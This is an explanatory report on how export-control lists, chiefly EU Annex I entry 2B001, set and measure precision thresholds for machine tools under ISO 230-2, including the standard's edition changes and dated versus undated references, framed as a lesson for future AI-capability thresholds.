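# Measurement standards in export-control thresholds, and what an equivalent for AI capabilities would need

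## What does an export-control threshold measure, and why does the test matter?

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A control list names the things that need a licence. Many of them are dual-use items, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines as items with both civil and military uses, including anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For example, the same milling machine can cut parts for a dishwasher pump or a uranium centrifuge. Factories buy so many milling machines that requiring a licence for each would overwhelm the licensing offices, so the lists control only machines that reach a set level of precision, called a threshold.

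In late 2025 the EU's threshold for certain lathes was 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Sellers and customs officers can apply that figure only if they know which property of the lathe it describes and how to measure it. If the method changes, the same lathe can move from one side of the threshold to the other.

### How a regime's entry becomes law

Groups of states called regimes write most of the entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and related dual-use goods, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers goods useful for nuclear programmes. The Missile Technology Control Regime deals with missiles, and the Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. Members of a regime agree on a common list, but it binds companies only through a law in each member state.

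In the EU the law is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission has to keep the annex in line with what member states have accepted in the regimes, and it does so by delegated regulation, a kind of law that Parliament and the Council of the EU empower it to make. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), it usually updates the annex at least once a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) traces the November 2025 edition to an NSG text of July 2024 and a Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. The Commission adopted that edition on 8 September 2025 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the new annex took effect on 15 November, more than eleven months after the Wassenaar list. The trade-software company AEB reported in *Check your material master* (2026)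 that a successor came into force on 20 November 2026.

The 2025 annex also covers technologies that EU member states endorsed but the regimes could not unanimously agree on (University of Liège, *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, 2025). These appear to be the entries whose last three digits are 501 or higher, such as 4A506 for quantum computers.

Great Britain applies an older EU text, Regulation 428/2009, which it kept after leaving the Union, and its own Export Control Order 2008. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) gathers these laws into one document and marks where entries come from, with [W] for Wassenaar and [N] for the NSG's dual-use list. This guide has no legal force, so a regime's change applies to British exporters only when ministers amend the underlying laws. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation,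 Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced amendments to reflect the regimes' 2025 reviews. Ministers laid them before Parliament on 3 November and planned to bring them into force on 1 December, according to the updated notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Northern Ireland follows the EU's current regulation instead, so for at least eleven days in late November 2026 its exporters and those in Great Britain worked from different editions of the control list.

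In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Commerce Control List as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations and amends it by publishing rules in the Federal Register. All three jurisdictions number their entries the same way. In 2B001, the machine-tool entry, 2 stands for materials processing and B for test, inspection and production equipment. An exporter can therefore find the matching entry abroad quickly, though its limits may differ for months while one government completes its own procedure.

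### Accuracy, repeatability, scatter and uncertainty

Export-control lists set limits on properties that have everyday names but technical meanings. Suppose someone weighs a 1,000-gram reference weight five times on each of two kitchen scales.

| Scale | Readings (g) | Largest error | Highest minus lowest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 1,012; 1,013; 1,011; 1,012; 1,012 | 13 g | 2 g | 0.7 g |
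| Spring | 992; 1,006; 1,001; 997; 1,004 | 8 g | 14 g | 5.6 g |

The digital scale reads about 12 grams heavy every time. That constant part of the error is systematic, and the owner could correct it by subtracting 12 grams. The spring scale is right on average, but its readings vary from one weighing to the next. This variation is called scatter, and subtracting a fixed amount can't remove it.

For most of the categories that use the word, Annex I defines accuracy as the maximum deviation of a reading from an accepted standard or true value. That deviation is 13 grams for the digital scale and 8 grams for the spring scale. Repeatability is how closely repeated readings agree with one another, whether or not they are correct. The digital scale is far more repeatable.

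A law might control kitchen scales "of 10 grams or better". If the threshold refers to accuracy, the spring scale needs a licence and the digital one does not. If it refers to repeatability, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest readings, only the digital scale needs one. If repeatability is instead measured as the standard deviation, a common measure of typical scatter, both need a licence, even though the same ten readings are used in each case.

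Real control lists have the same problem. For navigation instruments, Annex I defines "repeatability" by a standard of the engineering association IEEE and expresses it as one standard deviation. For machine tools it uses a different quantity, unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR), which is how closely a machine axis returns to the same point when it approaches from one direction. A tester obtains one value for forward approaches and one for backward, and the smaller of the two is the UPR. An axis that scores 0.8 micrometres forward and 1.0 backward therefore has a UPR of 0.8, and a 0.9 limit would control the machine. If the rule took the larger value, the same limit would not control it.

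Unlike scatter in the product, measurement uncertainty concerns the tester's own knowledge. The reference weight may be slightly off, or the kitchen table may slope. In Category 2, materials processing, Annex I defines uncertainty as the range around a reading that contains the correct value with 95 per cent confidence. If a tester measures the spring scale's largest error as 8 grams, but only to within 3 grams, the true figure lies somewhere between 5 and 11, and the 10-gram line falls inside that range. Lawmakers have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Under the European Commission text, users leave uncertainty out of account for UPR and take the measured value as it stands.

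### One entry taken apart

Entry 2B001 of the November 2025 annex includes milling machines that can move five or more axes together in a coordinated way. (AEB's summary of the 2026 edition mentions chipmaking equipment, special materials and aerospace technology, among other things, and no change to machine tools.)

The entry first defines the item as a machine tool that removes metals, ceramics or composites and can, according to the manufacturer's specification, be fitted with electronic numerical control. A machine sold without its controller therefore still falls under the entry if the specification allows for one.

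The property is UPR, and the limit depends on how far the axis travels:

| Travel of the linear axis | Controlled if UPR is equal to or below |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 m | 0.9 μm |
| 1 m to less than 4 m | 1.4 μm |
| 4 m or more | 6.0 μm |

A lower unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR) means a more precise axis, so a machine needs an export licence if even one of its linear axes is at or below the limit. The limit is higher for longer axes because the same precision is harder to achieve over a longer distance. An axis with a UPR of 1.2 micrometres is controlled if it travels 110 centimetres but not if it travels 90.

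The test conditions are given elsewhere. The definition of UPR, at the front of the annex, refers to the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 230-2:2014, and a technical note at the start of section 2B specifies which clause testers must follow. The note also requires them to test axes longer than two metres in two-metre segments and report the smallest value from any segment. A term in double quotation marks is defined at the front of the annex, and a term in single quotation marks is defined in a nearby technical note.

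Other notes define what counts as a five-axis milling machine. A spindle that tilts during machining counts as a rotary axis, but a second axis parallel to the main one is not counted. A machine that can both turn and mill must go through the tests for each. Further notes exclude machines limited to making dental prostheses, crankshafts or engraved jewellery from 2B001, however fine their UPR. The notes are part of the regulation, which is binding in its entirety, so they bind exporters as much as the 0.9 figure does. An exporter who checks only the number can wrongly conclude that a machine is controlled or that it is not.

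The threshold also affects controls on technology. Annex I controls technology "required" to develop or produce a listed item, defined as the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance level. Drawings for an ordinary machine bed may be exported freely, but the know-how that improves an axis from 1.2 micrometres to 0.9 may not. Any flaw in the test therefore also affects which technology is controlled.

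### Four ways to fix the measurement

The shortest way to specify a test is to cite a published standard by number and year. Entry 2B006 covers coordinate measuring machines, which touch a part with a probe to check its dimensions. It controls them when their maximum permissible error is equal to or below (1.7 + L/1,000) micrometres "according to ISO 10360-2:2009", where L is the measured length in millimetres. For a length of 500 millimetres, the limit is 2.2 micrometres. The citation brings in the whole of a long technical document, so the drafters don't have to write their own test, but they depend on how other people wrote the standard.

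Sometimes no standard covers what the regulator needs, and the list sets out its own procedure in a technical note. Testing each machine before export would be slow, so section 2B allows a manufacturer to declare a "stated" UPR for a whole model. Under the note's sampling rule, the manufacturer chooses five machines, measures every linear axis on each using ISO 230-2:2014, and averages the five results for each axis.

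An entry can also state the test conditions itself. Another part of 2B006 covers laser measuring systems that can achieve an uncertainty of (1.6 + L/2,000) nanometres or less, when corrected for the way air bends light and measured over 30 seconds at 20 ± 0.01 °C. A metre of steel grows by about a tenth of a micrometre when it warms by 0.01 °C, which is some fifty times the uncertainty that the entry allows over that metre. Without the temperature band, two laboratories testing the same instrument in good faith could reach opposite conclusions. However, this method fixes only the conditions the drafters thought of.

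A formula removes much of the laboratory work. For certain light sensors, Annex I defines radiant sensitivity, the current a sensor produces per unit of light, as 0.807 × wavelength in nanometres × quantum efficiency, the share of incoming light particles that release an electron. At 800 nanometres and 25 per cent efficiency, the result is about 161 milliamperes per watt. The annex specifies that efficiency be entered as a decimal, because manufacturers usually quote it as a percentage and entering 25 instead of 0.25 would inflate the answer a hundredfold. Computers also have a rating that is calculated from a formula, without running a program.

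Most entries mix these methods. 2B001 alone relies on a cited standard, a written sampling procedure and conditions for long axes.

### Dated and undated references

When a control list cites ISO 230-2, the standard becomes part of the legal text although no legislature wrote it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A dated reference, such as ISO 230-2:2014, fixes one edition, so later revisions don't change the law. An undated reference follows the newest edition, so ISO can change what the law covers without a vote by the states that adopted the list.

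Annex I contains both kinds of reference. Its definition of frequency bands "allocated by the ITU", the UN agency for telecommunications, expressly follows the current edition of the ITU's Radio Regulations. For precision ball bearings, the annex cites tolerance classes of ISO 492 without a year, leaving the reader to assume the newest edition. It even cites ISO 10360-2 both ways. The entry on coordinate measuring machines names the 2009 edition, while the definition of measurement uncertainty gives no year. The difference looks more like the result of many people drafting over many years than a deliberate choice, and the definition of "contouring control" still refers to a draft ISO standard from 1980.

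Many citations add "or national equivalents", which lets a manufacturer use a national standard in place of the international one. One bearing entry names an equivalent, the American ABEC-9 class, but more often the exporter has to work out what qualifies. The annex's general definitions explain "equivalent standards" only for Category 1, special materials, where a standard qualifies if a single EU or Wassenaar state recognises it. A comparable test with a slightly different procedure can give a slightly different result, which at a limit of 0.9 micrometres may decide whether the machine needs a licence.

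An exporter who ships an item that meets a control threshold without a licence breaks the law, and under Regulation 2021/821 member states must set penalties severe enough to deter this. The threshold for a lathe is based on decades of work by standards bodies. Lawmakers have begun to set thresholds for AI models too, with much less of that work to draw on. For both, the question is what lawmakers must specify before a number can determine a legal duty.

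## How does ISO 230-2 produce the number that controls a machine tool?

A machine tool passes its own errors on to the parts it cuts. Errors of a few micrometres make no difference in a dishwasher pump, but they matter in a part that spins very fast. If the centre of mass of a one-kilogram rotor lies 10 micrometres off its axis, then at 1,000 revolutions a second the rotor pulls on its bearings with a force of about 395 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40-kilogram load. Uranium centrifuges, missile gyroscopes and jet engines all depend on fast rotors, so a state that can't buy precise machine tools will find them harder to build.

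The European Commission's Annex I gives no reasons for its limits, but the entries around 2B001 suggest the same concern. They include machines that shape metal tubes into missile motor cases and systems that inspect hemishells, which are hollow half-spheres of the kind used in nuclear weapon cores.

Entry 2B001 uses unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR) for most machines, which excludes constant errors, while 2B201, an older entry for nuclear purposes, still uses overall accuracy. A good argument for UPR is that a buyer can map a machine's constant errors and correct them in software, so the remaining scatter is a better guide to what the machine can eventually make.

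### Preparing the machine

The test for UPR comes from ISO 230-2:2014, the second part of ISO's *Test code for machine tools*. ISO confirmed this fourth edition without revision in February 2025. The standard's stated uses include acceptance tests, in which a buyer checks a new machine against the contract, and comparisons between machines, but not export control.

A tester measures one axis at a time, on a complete machine with no workpiece. The usual instrument is a laser interferometer, which measures distance by combining light beams. It records how far the part that holds the cutting tool has moved relative to the part that holds the workpiece.

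The tester deals with temperature first. Ideally, the machine and the instrument are both at 20 °C, after standing in the room overnight, away from draughts and sunlight. If the room is warmer or cooler, the tester corrects the results to 20 °C by calculating the expansion or contraction of the machine and the instrument. ISO puts the uncertainty left after this correction at typically 2 micrometres or more per metre for each degree away from 20 °C. For a one-metre axis at 23 °C, that is 6 micrometres, several times the limits in 2B001.

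UPR mostly avoids this problem, because a steady temperature shifts every reading by the same amount and leaves the scatter unchanged. But if the machine warms up during the test, each approach ends a little further along than the one before, and the drift counts as scatter. The tester therefore has to warm up the machine first, as its manufacturer specifies or as the manufacturer and buyer agree. If they have specified nothing, the tester can run the whole test once without recording, or make only the movements needed to set up the instrument. These two options may leave the machine in quite different states, so the tester has to record the choice in the test report.

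### Choosing where to measure

The tester next picks target positions, the points to which the machine will try to move. For an axis of up to two metres, there must be at least five targets, and at least five per metre. Their positions follow a formula:

Pᵢ = (i − 1)p + r

Here i is the number of the target, p is the regular spacing between targets, and r is a random amount that shifts each target off the grid. If the tester knows nothing about the machine's repeating errors, r can be up to 30 per cent of p in either direction.

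Many machines use a long screw to drive the axis, and a flaw in its thread causes an error that recurs with every turn. If all the targets lay a whole number of turns apart, every reading would come from the same point in the turn, and the error would not show. The random shift prevents this by spreading the readings over the turn.

Many machines also store a table of corrections for their known errors at certain points along the axis. In acceptance tests and later checks on machines in use, the targets must not coincide with those points, because the machine's errors are likely to be unusually small there. The rule matters more for accuracy than for UPR, because a stored correction removes constant error but not scatter.

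### From fifty readings to one value

The machine then moves to each target in turn and stops long enough for the instrument to take a reading. It does this five times from each direction, so a test with five targets produces 50 readings.

The arrows ↑ and ↓ mark forward and backward approaches. For each reading, the tester first calculates the deviation, the position the machine actually reached minus the target. For the forward approaches to target i, the standard then defines:

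- the mean deviation, x̄ᵢ↑ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, where n is the number of approaches (five);
- the standard deviation, sᵢ↑ = √[Σ(xⱼ − x̄ᵢ↑)² / (n − 1)];
- the repeatability at that target, Rᵢ↑ = 4sᵢ↑;
- the repeatability of the whole axis, R↑, which is the largest Rᵢ↑ at any target.

The same steps for the backward approaches give R↓. ISO 230-2 therefore gives one value for each direction, and Annex I defines the UPR as the smaller of the two.

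In an invented example, one axis of a lathe travels 800 millimetres, and the five forward deviations at its worst target are 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.9 micrometres. Their mean is 1.1. The differences from the mean are −0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 0.10. Dividing that sum by four gives 0.025, and its square root is 0.158. Four times 0.158 is 0.63 micrometres.

The backward deviations at the same target are 2.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7 micrometres. Their standard deviation is 0.3, so the repeatability is 1.2 micrometres. The table adds invented results for the other four targets.

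| Target (mm) | Forward, 4s (μm) | Backward, 4s (μm) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 203.1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 344.7 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| 561.8 | 0.47 | 1.05 |
| 707.9 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Largest | 0.63 | 1.20 |

The UPR is 0.63 micrometres. For a lathe axis shorter than one metre the limit is 0.9, so the lathe needs an export licence.

The UPR leaves out some errors that a buyer would care about. At the worst target, forward approaches end on average 1.1 micrometres beyond the target and backward approaches 2.0 beyond it. This 0.9 micrometre gap is called the reversal error, and slack in the drive is a common cause. A separate ISO measure, bi-directional repeatability, combines the reversal error with the scatter from both directions. For this target it is 1.82 micrometres, almost three times the UPR. An exporter who saw a "repeatability" of 1.8 in a brochure could wrongly conclude that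 the lathe was well clear of the limit.

The formula for s also ignores the order of the readings. If the five forward deviations had come in the order 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the result would still be 0.63, but the steady climb would suggest that the machine was still warming up and that its true scatter was smaller.

### Why four standard deviations?

A range of four standard deviations extends two above the mean and two below, so it contains about 95 per cent of the readings if they follow a bell curve. The multiple is a convention, and others are in use. Newport's *On the Origin of Motion Control Specifications*, a manufacturer's guide for buyers of positioning equipment, mentions two, four and six standard deviations as possible bases and advises buyers to ask which one a supplier has used. The instrument maker MKS uses three to specify the unidirectional repeatability of a positioner.

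For the forward readings above, three standard deviations come to 0.47 micrometres, four to 0.63 and six to 0.95. Using six would put the result over the 0.9 limit, so this axis would not make the lathe need a licence.

### The best direction, the worst target

ISO 230-2 uses the worst result along the axis, but the control list then uses the best of the available results, such as those for the two directions of travel or for several axes.

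For long axes, the list also uses the result from the best stretch. On axes over four metres, ISO 230-2 lets the manufacturer and the buyer agree how many two-metre stretches to test and where. Annex I instead requires one test on an axis of up to four metres, two on an axis of up to eight and three on an axis of up to twelve, with the stretches evenly spaced. A ten-metre axis is therefore tested from 1 to 3 metres, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. If the results are 6.4, 5.8 and 7.1 micrometres, the exporter must report 5.8, which is under the limit of 6.0 for a five-axis milling machine.

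This method fits the purpose of the control because a buyer who wants to make one small, precise part can place it on the best stretch of the axis and always approach from the better direction.

UPR is taken from the worst target, and each extra target is another chance of a high value, so a test with more targets is more likely to free the machine from control. ISO 230-2:2014 sets a minimum number of targets but no maximum. Suppose an axis shorter than one metre has readings that follow a bell curve, with a true standard deviation of 0.17 micrometres at every position. With five targets, about 73 per cent of tests would give a UPR of 0.9 micrometres or less, so the machine would probably need a licence. With twenty targets, which the standard also allows, only about 11 per cent would.

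Real axes are not uniform and their readings are not independent, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. But fixing the number of targets would easily have removed it.

### The limits by type of machine

The limits below, in micrometres, come from the November 2025 edition of Annex I.

| Machine | Axis under 1 m | 1 m to under 4 m | 4 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning, two or more coordinated axes | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
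| Milling, three linear axes and one rotary | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Milling, five or more coordinated axes | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Jig boring (very precise hole-making) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Grinding, three or four coordinated axes | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Grinding, five or more coordinated axes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

A milling machine with a two-metre axis and a UPR of 1.2 micrometres needs a licence if it can coordinate five axes, but not if it has three linear axes and one rotary axis. The gap between the two UPR limits widens with axis length, and at four metres or more the five-axis limit is more than five times as high. Five-axis machines are probably treated more strictly because they can cut complex curved shapes such as turbine blades and propellers.

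An ordinary milling machine with three linear axes and no rotary axis is not in the table. 2B001 does not cover it at any level of precision unless it is a jig borer or another special type, but 2B201 may cover it based on its accuracy.

UPR also does not decide every case within 2B001. Certain spark-erosion machines, which remove metal with electrical discharges, need a licence if they can coordinate two rotary axes, whatever their precision. Deep-hole drilling machines need one if they can drill deeper than five metres. Machines that cut with lasers or water jets need one if they have two coordinated rotary axes with a positioning accuracy better than 0.003 degrees.

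### One value for a whole model

A model's stated UPR is the average of five machines, so it can differ from the result for any one of them. Suppose the five measure 0.82, 0.95, 0.88, 1.01 and 0.94 micrometres on a short lathe axis. The average is 0.92, just above the limit, so if the lathe's other axes are also over their limits, the model does not need a licence. The machines that measured 0.82 and 0.88 would have needed one if the manufacturer had tested them individually.

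Averages can also work against the exporter. If the model's average were 0.88, a machine that measured 0.95 would be controlled along with the rest unless the exporter tested it separately. The technical note appears to allow this, since it presents the stated value as optional for manufacturers.

The note gives no rule for picking the five machines, such as random selection or drawing from different production batches, and it sets no limit on how much they may differ from one another. Under the parallel note to 2B201, a manufacturer can use stated values only if it provides them to the national authorities and the authorities accept them. The note to 2B001 has no such condition.

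Production also changes over time. A manufacturer may switch to a better supplier of screws or improve its assembly, and a model that was just outside the limit may move inside it. The note therefore provides that the builder "should be required to reaffirm the accuracy level once every eighteen months" if the model falls outside 2B001 but has an axis close to the limit. Close means within 0.7 micrometres, so for a limit of 0.9 the band runs up to 1.6. The lathe with the average of 0.92 falls well inside it. (The wording is clumsy. Read literally, the note compares the stated value with the specified UPR "of each machine tool model", but the comparison only makes sense if that refers to the limit.)

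The margin is a much larger share of a 0.9 micrometre limit than of a 6.0 micrometre limit. A very large five-axis machine with a stated UPR of 6.8 micrometres falls outside the band, although a 12 per cent improvement would bring it to the limit. A short axis at 1.6 micrometres would need a 44 per cent improvement to reach its limit.

### Who gains when the rules ignore uncertainty?

ISO 230-2:2014 includes an annex on estimating the uncertainty of the results. In the 2011 draft, part of which ISO publishes, the annex's headings cover the measuring device, its misalignment with the axis, the temperature correction and changes in the surroundings during the test. The technical note to section 2B excludes all of these sources of uncertainty for turning, milling and grinding machines.

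Under the rule, neither an exporter nor a licensing officer can use measurement uncertainty to dispute which side of the limit a machine falls on. If the limit is 0.9 micrometres and the uncertainty is 0.2, an exporter can't argue that a machine measuring 0.8 might really be at 1.0, nor can a licensing officer argue the reverse for one measuring 1.0.

But the rule isn't quite neutral, because imperfections in the test usually add to the scatter. If the machine's own standard deviation is 0.20 micrometres, a perfect test would give a repeatability of 0.80. If vibration and temperature changes independently add a standard deviation of 0.12, the combined standard deviation is √(0.20² + 0.12²), or 0.233, and the repeatability rises to 0.93. That puts the machine over the limit, so it is no longer controlled. The 2011 draft has a heading for correcting repeatability values for changes in the surroundings,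 but exporters who follow the control list have no duty to make this correction and, on a strict reading, may not be allowed to.

Near the limit, exporters who would rather not apply for a licence therefore benefit, and those who test carelessly benefit most. Commercial pressure works the other way, because customers pay for precision and manufacturers want to advertise a low figure. That pressure is probably stronger for most machines. It is weakest for a model just under the limit, where a slightly worse figure could spare the manufacturer a licence application for every sale.

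Chance also affects the result, because five readings are a small sample. If the errors follow a bell curve, the five forward readings from the lathe give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.8 micrometres for the true repeatability at that target. Averaging over five machines reduces this effect in a stated value, but an exporter who tests one machine doesn't get that benefit.

### The choices a protocol settles

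The table lists the choices behind a UPR figure for 2B001, along with who makes each one.

| Choice | Answer for 2B001 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Scatter when approaching from one direction | Control list |
| Edition of the standard | ISO 230-2:2014 or a national equivalent | Control list |
| State of the machine | Complete, level, no workpiece | ISO |
| Temperature | 20 °C, or results corrected to 20 °C | ISO |
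| Temperature change | Limit in degrees per hour, for the test and the 12 hours before it | Manufacturer and buyer |
| Warm-up | Any suitable routine, named in the report | Manufacturer, or both |
| Built-in error correction | Allowed, with a note in the report | ISO |
| Approach speed | No fixed value | Manufacturer and buyer |
| Number of targets | At least five, and at least five per metre | ISO sets the minimum, tester the number |
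| Position of targets | Random shifts from an even grid | ISO |
| Repetitions | Five from each direction | ISO |
| Statistic | Four standard deviations | ISO |
| Several targets | Largest value counts | ISO |
| Two directions | Smaller value counts | Control list |
| Axes over two metres | Evenly spaced two-metre stretches, smallest value counts | Control list |
| Several axes | One axis at or below its limit is enough | Control list |
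| Units to test | Each machine, or the average of five | Exporter chooses |
| Repeat tests | Every 18 months for models near the limit | Control list |
| Measurement uncertainty | Ignored | Control list |
| Value exactly on the limit | Licence needed | Control list |
| Contents of the report | Temperatures, warm-up, position of instruments and of the other axes | ISO |

The rows that ISO leaves to the manufacturer and the buyer reflect the standard's origin in the machine-tool trade. A buyer who has paid for precision will object to a test with a short warm-up or an unrealistic approach speed, so the two sides can safely settle such details. When an exporter tests a machine to see whether it needs a licence, there may not be a buyer yet, and a buyer abroad may prefer a result that avoids the licence. The control list replaces the agreement with a fixed rule for long axes, but leaves approach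 speed, warm-up and temperature change as they are in the ISO standard. An exporter can therefore pick conditions that make a machine look less precise and still comply with ISO 230-2:2014.

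## What happens when the standard changes and the control list does not?

ISO revises its standards for the people who use them most, which for ISO 230-2 are machine-tool makers and their customers. The standard has had four editions since 1988, and the second lowered the accuracy figure of machines that had not changed.

### Four editions of one test

| Edition | Accuracy is based on | Repeatability in one direction | Other changes |
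|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Means ± 3 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations | – |
| 1997 | Means ± 2 standard deviations | 4 standard deviations | One standard order of approaches; two new measures of constant error |
| 2006 | As in 1997 | As in 1997 | Probably the annex on estimating uncertainty |
| 2014 | As in 1997 | As in 1997 | Several test stretches on axes over four metres; annexes on repeating errors and on other instruments |

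Positioning accuracy, which control lists then used for machine tools, combines an axis's constant errors with its scatter. Under the first edition, ISO's *Acceptance code for machine tools* (1988), the tester finds the mean deviation at each target position in each direction, then marks the points three standard deviations above and below each mean. The accuracy is the distance between the highest and lowest marks on the axis.

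In December 1997 the committee reduced the multiple of the standard deviation from three to two. ISO explained in the introduction to the revised standard that the committee wanted to follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, a general reference for reporting results in every field. On a bell curve, three standard deviations either side of the mean cover about 99.7 per cent of readings, and two cover about 95 per cent. Since the multiple is only a convention, the committee had a good reason to adopt the one that others were using.

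The 1997 edition also removed a shortcut for estimating the standard deviation. The 1988 edition let testers either use the usual formula or divide the gap between the highest and lowest of five readings by 2.326. For readings of 2.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7 micrometres, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 0.30 and a repeatability of 1.80 micrometres, while the shortcut gives 0.26 and 1.55.

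The committee dealt with the uncertainty of the test itself later. The 1988 edition acknowledges that the measurements are too few to estimate a confidence level accurately. The 1997 edition has no annex on test uncertainty. The 2014 edition has one, but ISO does not list it among that year's additions, so it was probably added in 2006.

### One axis, two results

Suppose the forward mean deviations of a lathe axis range from 0 to 2 micrometres along its length. The backward means are 1 micrometre higher at every point, so the two sets together span 3 micrometres. The standard deviation is 0.6 micrometres everywhere.

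- 1988 edition: 3 + (6 × 0.6) = 6.6 micrometres
- 1997 edition: 3 + (4 × 0.6) = 5.4 micrometres

With a limit of 6 micrometres, the lathe needs an export licence under the second calculation but not the first. If a control list had cited ISO 230-2 without a year, lathes like this one would have come under control in December 1997, although no government had decided to control them.

No single factor converts accuracy under one edition into accuracy under the other. When the standard deviation is the same everywhere, the two results differ by twice that standard deviation, which can't be worked out from the accuracy figure alone. Another axis, with means that span 5.4 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.2, would also score 6.6 under the 1988 edition but 6.2 under the 1997 one, so it would be above the limit of 6 both times. A licensing officer who sees only "accuracy 5.4 μm (ISO 230-2:1997)"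 in a brochure can't tell whether the 1988 figure is above or below 6.

### How the control lists responded

The EU kept the 1988 edition for decades. In November 2007 the annex to *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) used it to set limits of 6 micrometres for lathes and 4 micrometres for most grinding machines. The nuclear entry, 2B201, which carries over the NSG's machine-tool controls, used the same edition and set a limit of 6 micrometres for milling machines.

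The July 2014 text of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) still used the same limits and edition, although ISO had by then published its fourth edition. Under a footnote, manufacturers who calculated accuracy under the 1997 edition were to consult the authorities of their own member state. The footnote didn't include a conversion rule, so two national authorities could treat the same lathe differently. It also didn't mention the 2006 edition, which had replaced the 1997 one.

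The United States moved to a newer edition sooner. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013), the US limit for lathes was 4.5 micrometres under the 2006 edition until June 2013, when the Bureau cut it to 3.0. The earlier figure looks like the old limit of 6 restated for the smaller multiple. But 4.5 under the new edition matches 6 under the old one only for an axis whose means span 1.5 micrometres and whose standard deviation is 0.75. For other axes the two limits could disagree, in either direction:

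| Span of means (μm) | Standard deviation (μm) | 1988 edition, limit 6.0 | 2006 edition, limit 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.20 | 5.2, licence needed | 4.8, no licence |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 6.2, no licence | 4.3, licence needed |

In early 2013, then, a manufacturer of the first lathe had to apply for a licence in the EU but not in the United States. For the second lathe, only the US manufacturer had to apply. The new US limit of 3.0 widened the gap for at least another year. An axis with a span of 2 micrometres and a standard deviation of 0.5 scored 4.0 in the United States and 5.0 in the EU, and only the EU required a licence.

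Some references to the 1988 edition lasted much longer. *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, a schedule to a set of UK sanctions regulations, still cited it in August 2024 for machine tools outside 2B001 and 2B201 with a positioning accuracy of 30 micrometres or better. The edition matters less at such a coarse limit. With a standard deviation of 0.6 micrometres, changing editions moves the result by only 1.2 micrometres, or 4 per cent of the limit. But an exporter close to the limit still has to find the 1988 edition, which ISO lists as withdrawn, or persuade the authorities to accept a newer calculation.

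### Why Wassenaar gave up accuracy

In December 2014 the Wassenaar states replaced accuracy with unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR) for turning, milling, grinding and jig boring machines. The main reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), is that UPR represents the best accuracy a machine tool can reach. The Bureau added that the change "may solve a loophole" in measuring accuracy, which depends on compensation.

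Compensation here means the machine's stored corrections for constant errors. The older lists required manufacturers to measure accuracy "with all compensations available", meaning after every feasible correction for that model. The Bureau doesn't describe the loophole, but it was probably that a manufacturer could test and ship a machine with few corrections, report poor accuracy, and leave the buyer to add the rest. The definition was meant to prevent this, but the manufacturer knew best which corrections were feasible. Constant errors don't affect UPR, so leaving out corrections no longer helps an exporter.

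Used machines were a problem, because their papers often gave only accuracy. The Bureau suggested a rule of thumb, which it attributed to ISO: "a factor of 1 to 3" between accuracy and UPR. The phrase could mean a fixed ratio of one to three or anything from one to three. The new limits suggest the first reading:

| Five-axis milling machine | Accuracy limit, 2013 (μm) | UPR limit, 2015 (μm) | Ratio |
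|---|---|---|---|
| Axis under 1 m | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Axis just over 1 m | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Axis of 4 m | 18.5 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

(The 2013 limit for axes of two metres or more came from a formula, 4.5 + 7 × (L − 2), with L in metres. The limit for the shortest axes has since fallen to 0.9.)

The ratio is a poor guide to a single machine. The invented lathe axis above has an accuracy of 5.4 micrometres under the newer editions and a UPR of 2.4 micrometres, a ratio of 2.25. The two axes in the earlier table have ratios of 6.0 and 1.1. Estimating UPR by dividing accuracy by three would make the first of those two axes look half as precise as it is, and the second more than twice as precise.

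UPR is also more sensitive to the edition of the standard than accuracy was. Going from three standard deviations to two lowers the lathe's accuracy figure by 18 per cent but its repeatability figure by a third, from 3.6 to 2.4 micrometres. If ISO changed the multiple again, an undated reference would distort the control much more now than it would have in 1997.

### The case for citing a year

The simplest argument for a dated reference is that it gives certainty, which matters most when a mistake is a crime. An exporter who tests a model in March knows that the same calculation will apply in September, and a court can establish which text applied on the day of a shipment.

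The other argument against an undated reference is that it would give ISO's members and committee experts a say in which machines need a licence, through a text written for another purpose. ISO publishes a standard if at least 75 per cent of the votes cast by national standards bodies are in favour. Its members include the standards bodies of China and Iran, countries to which Western governments refuse many export licences, and machine-tool manufacturers send experts to its committees. The cover of the 2011 draft did remind reviewers that governments might one day refer to the standard in their regulations.

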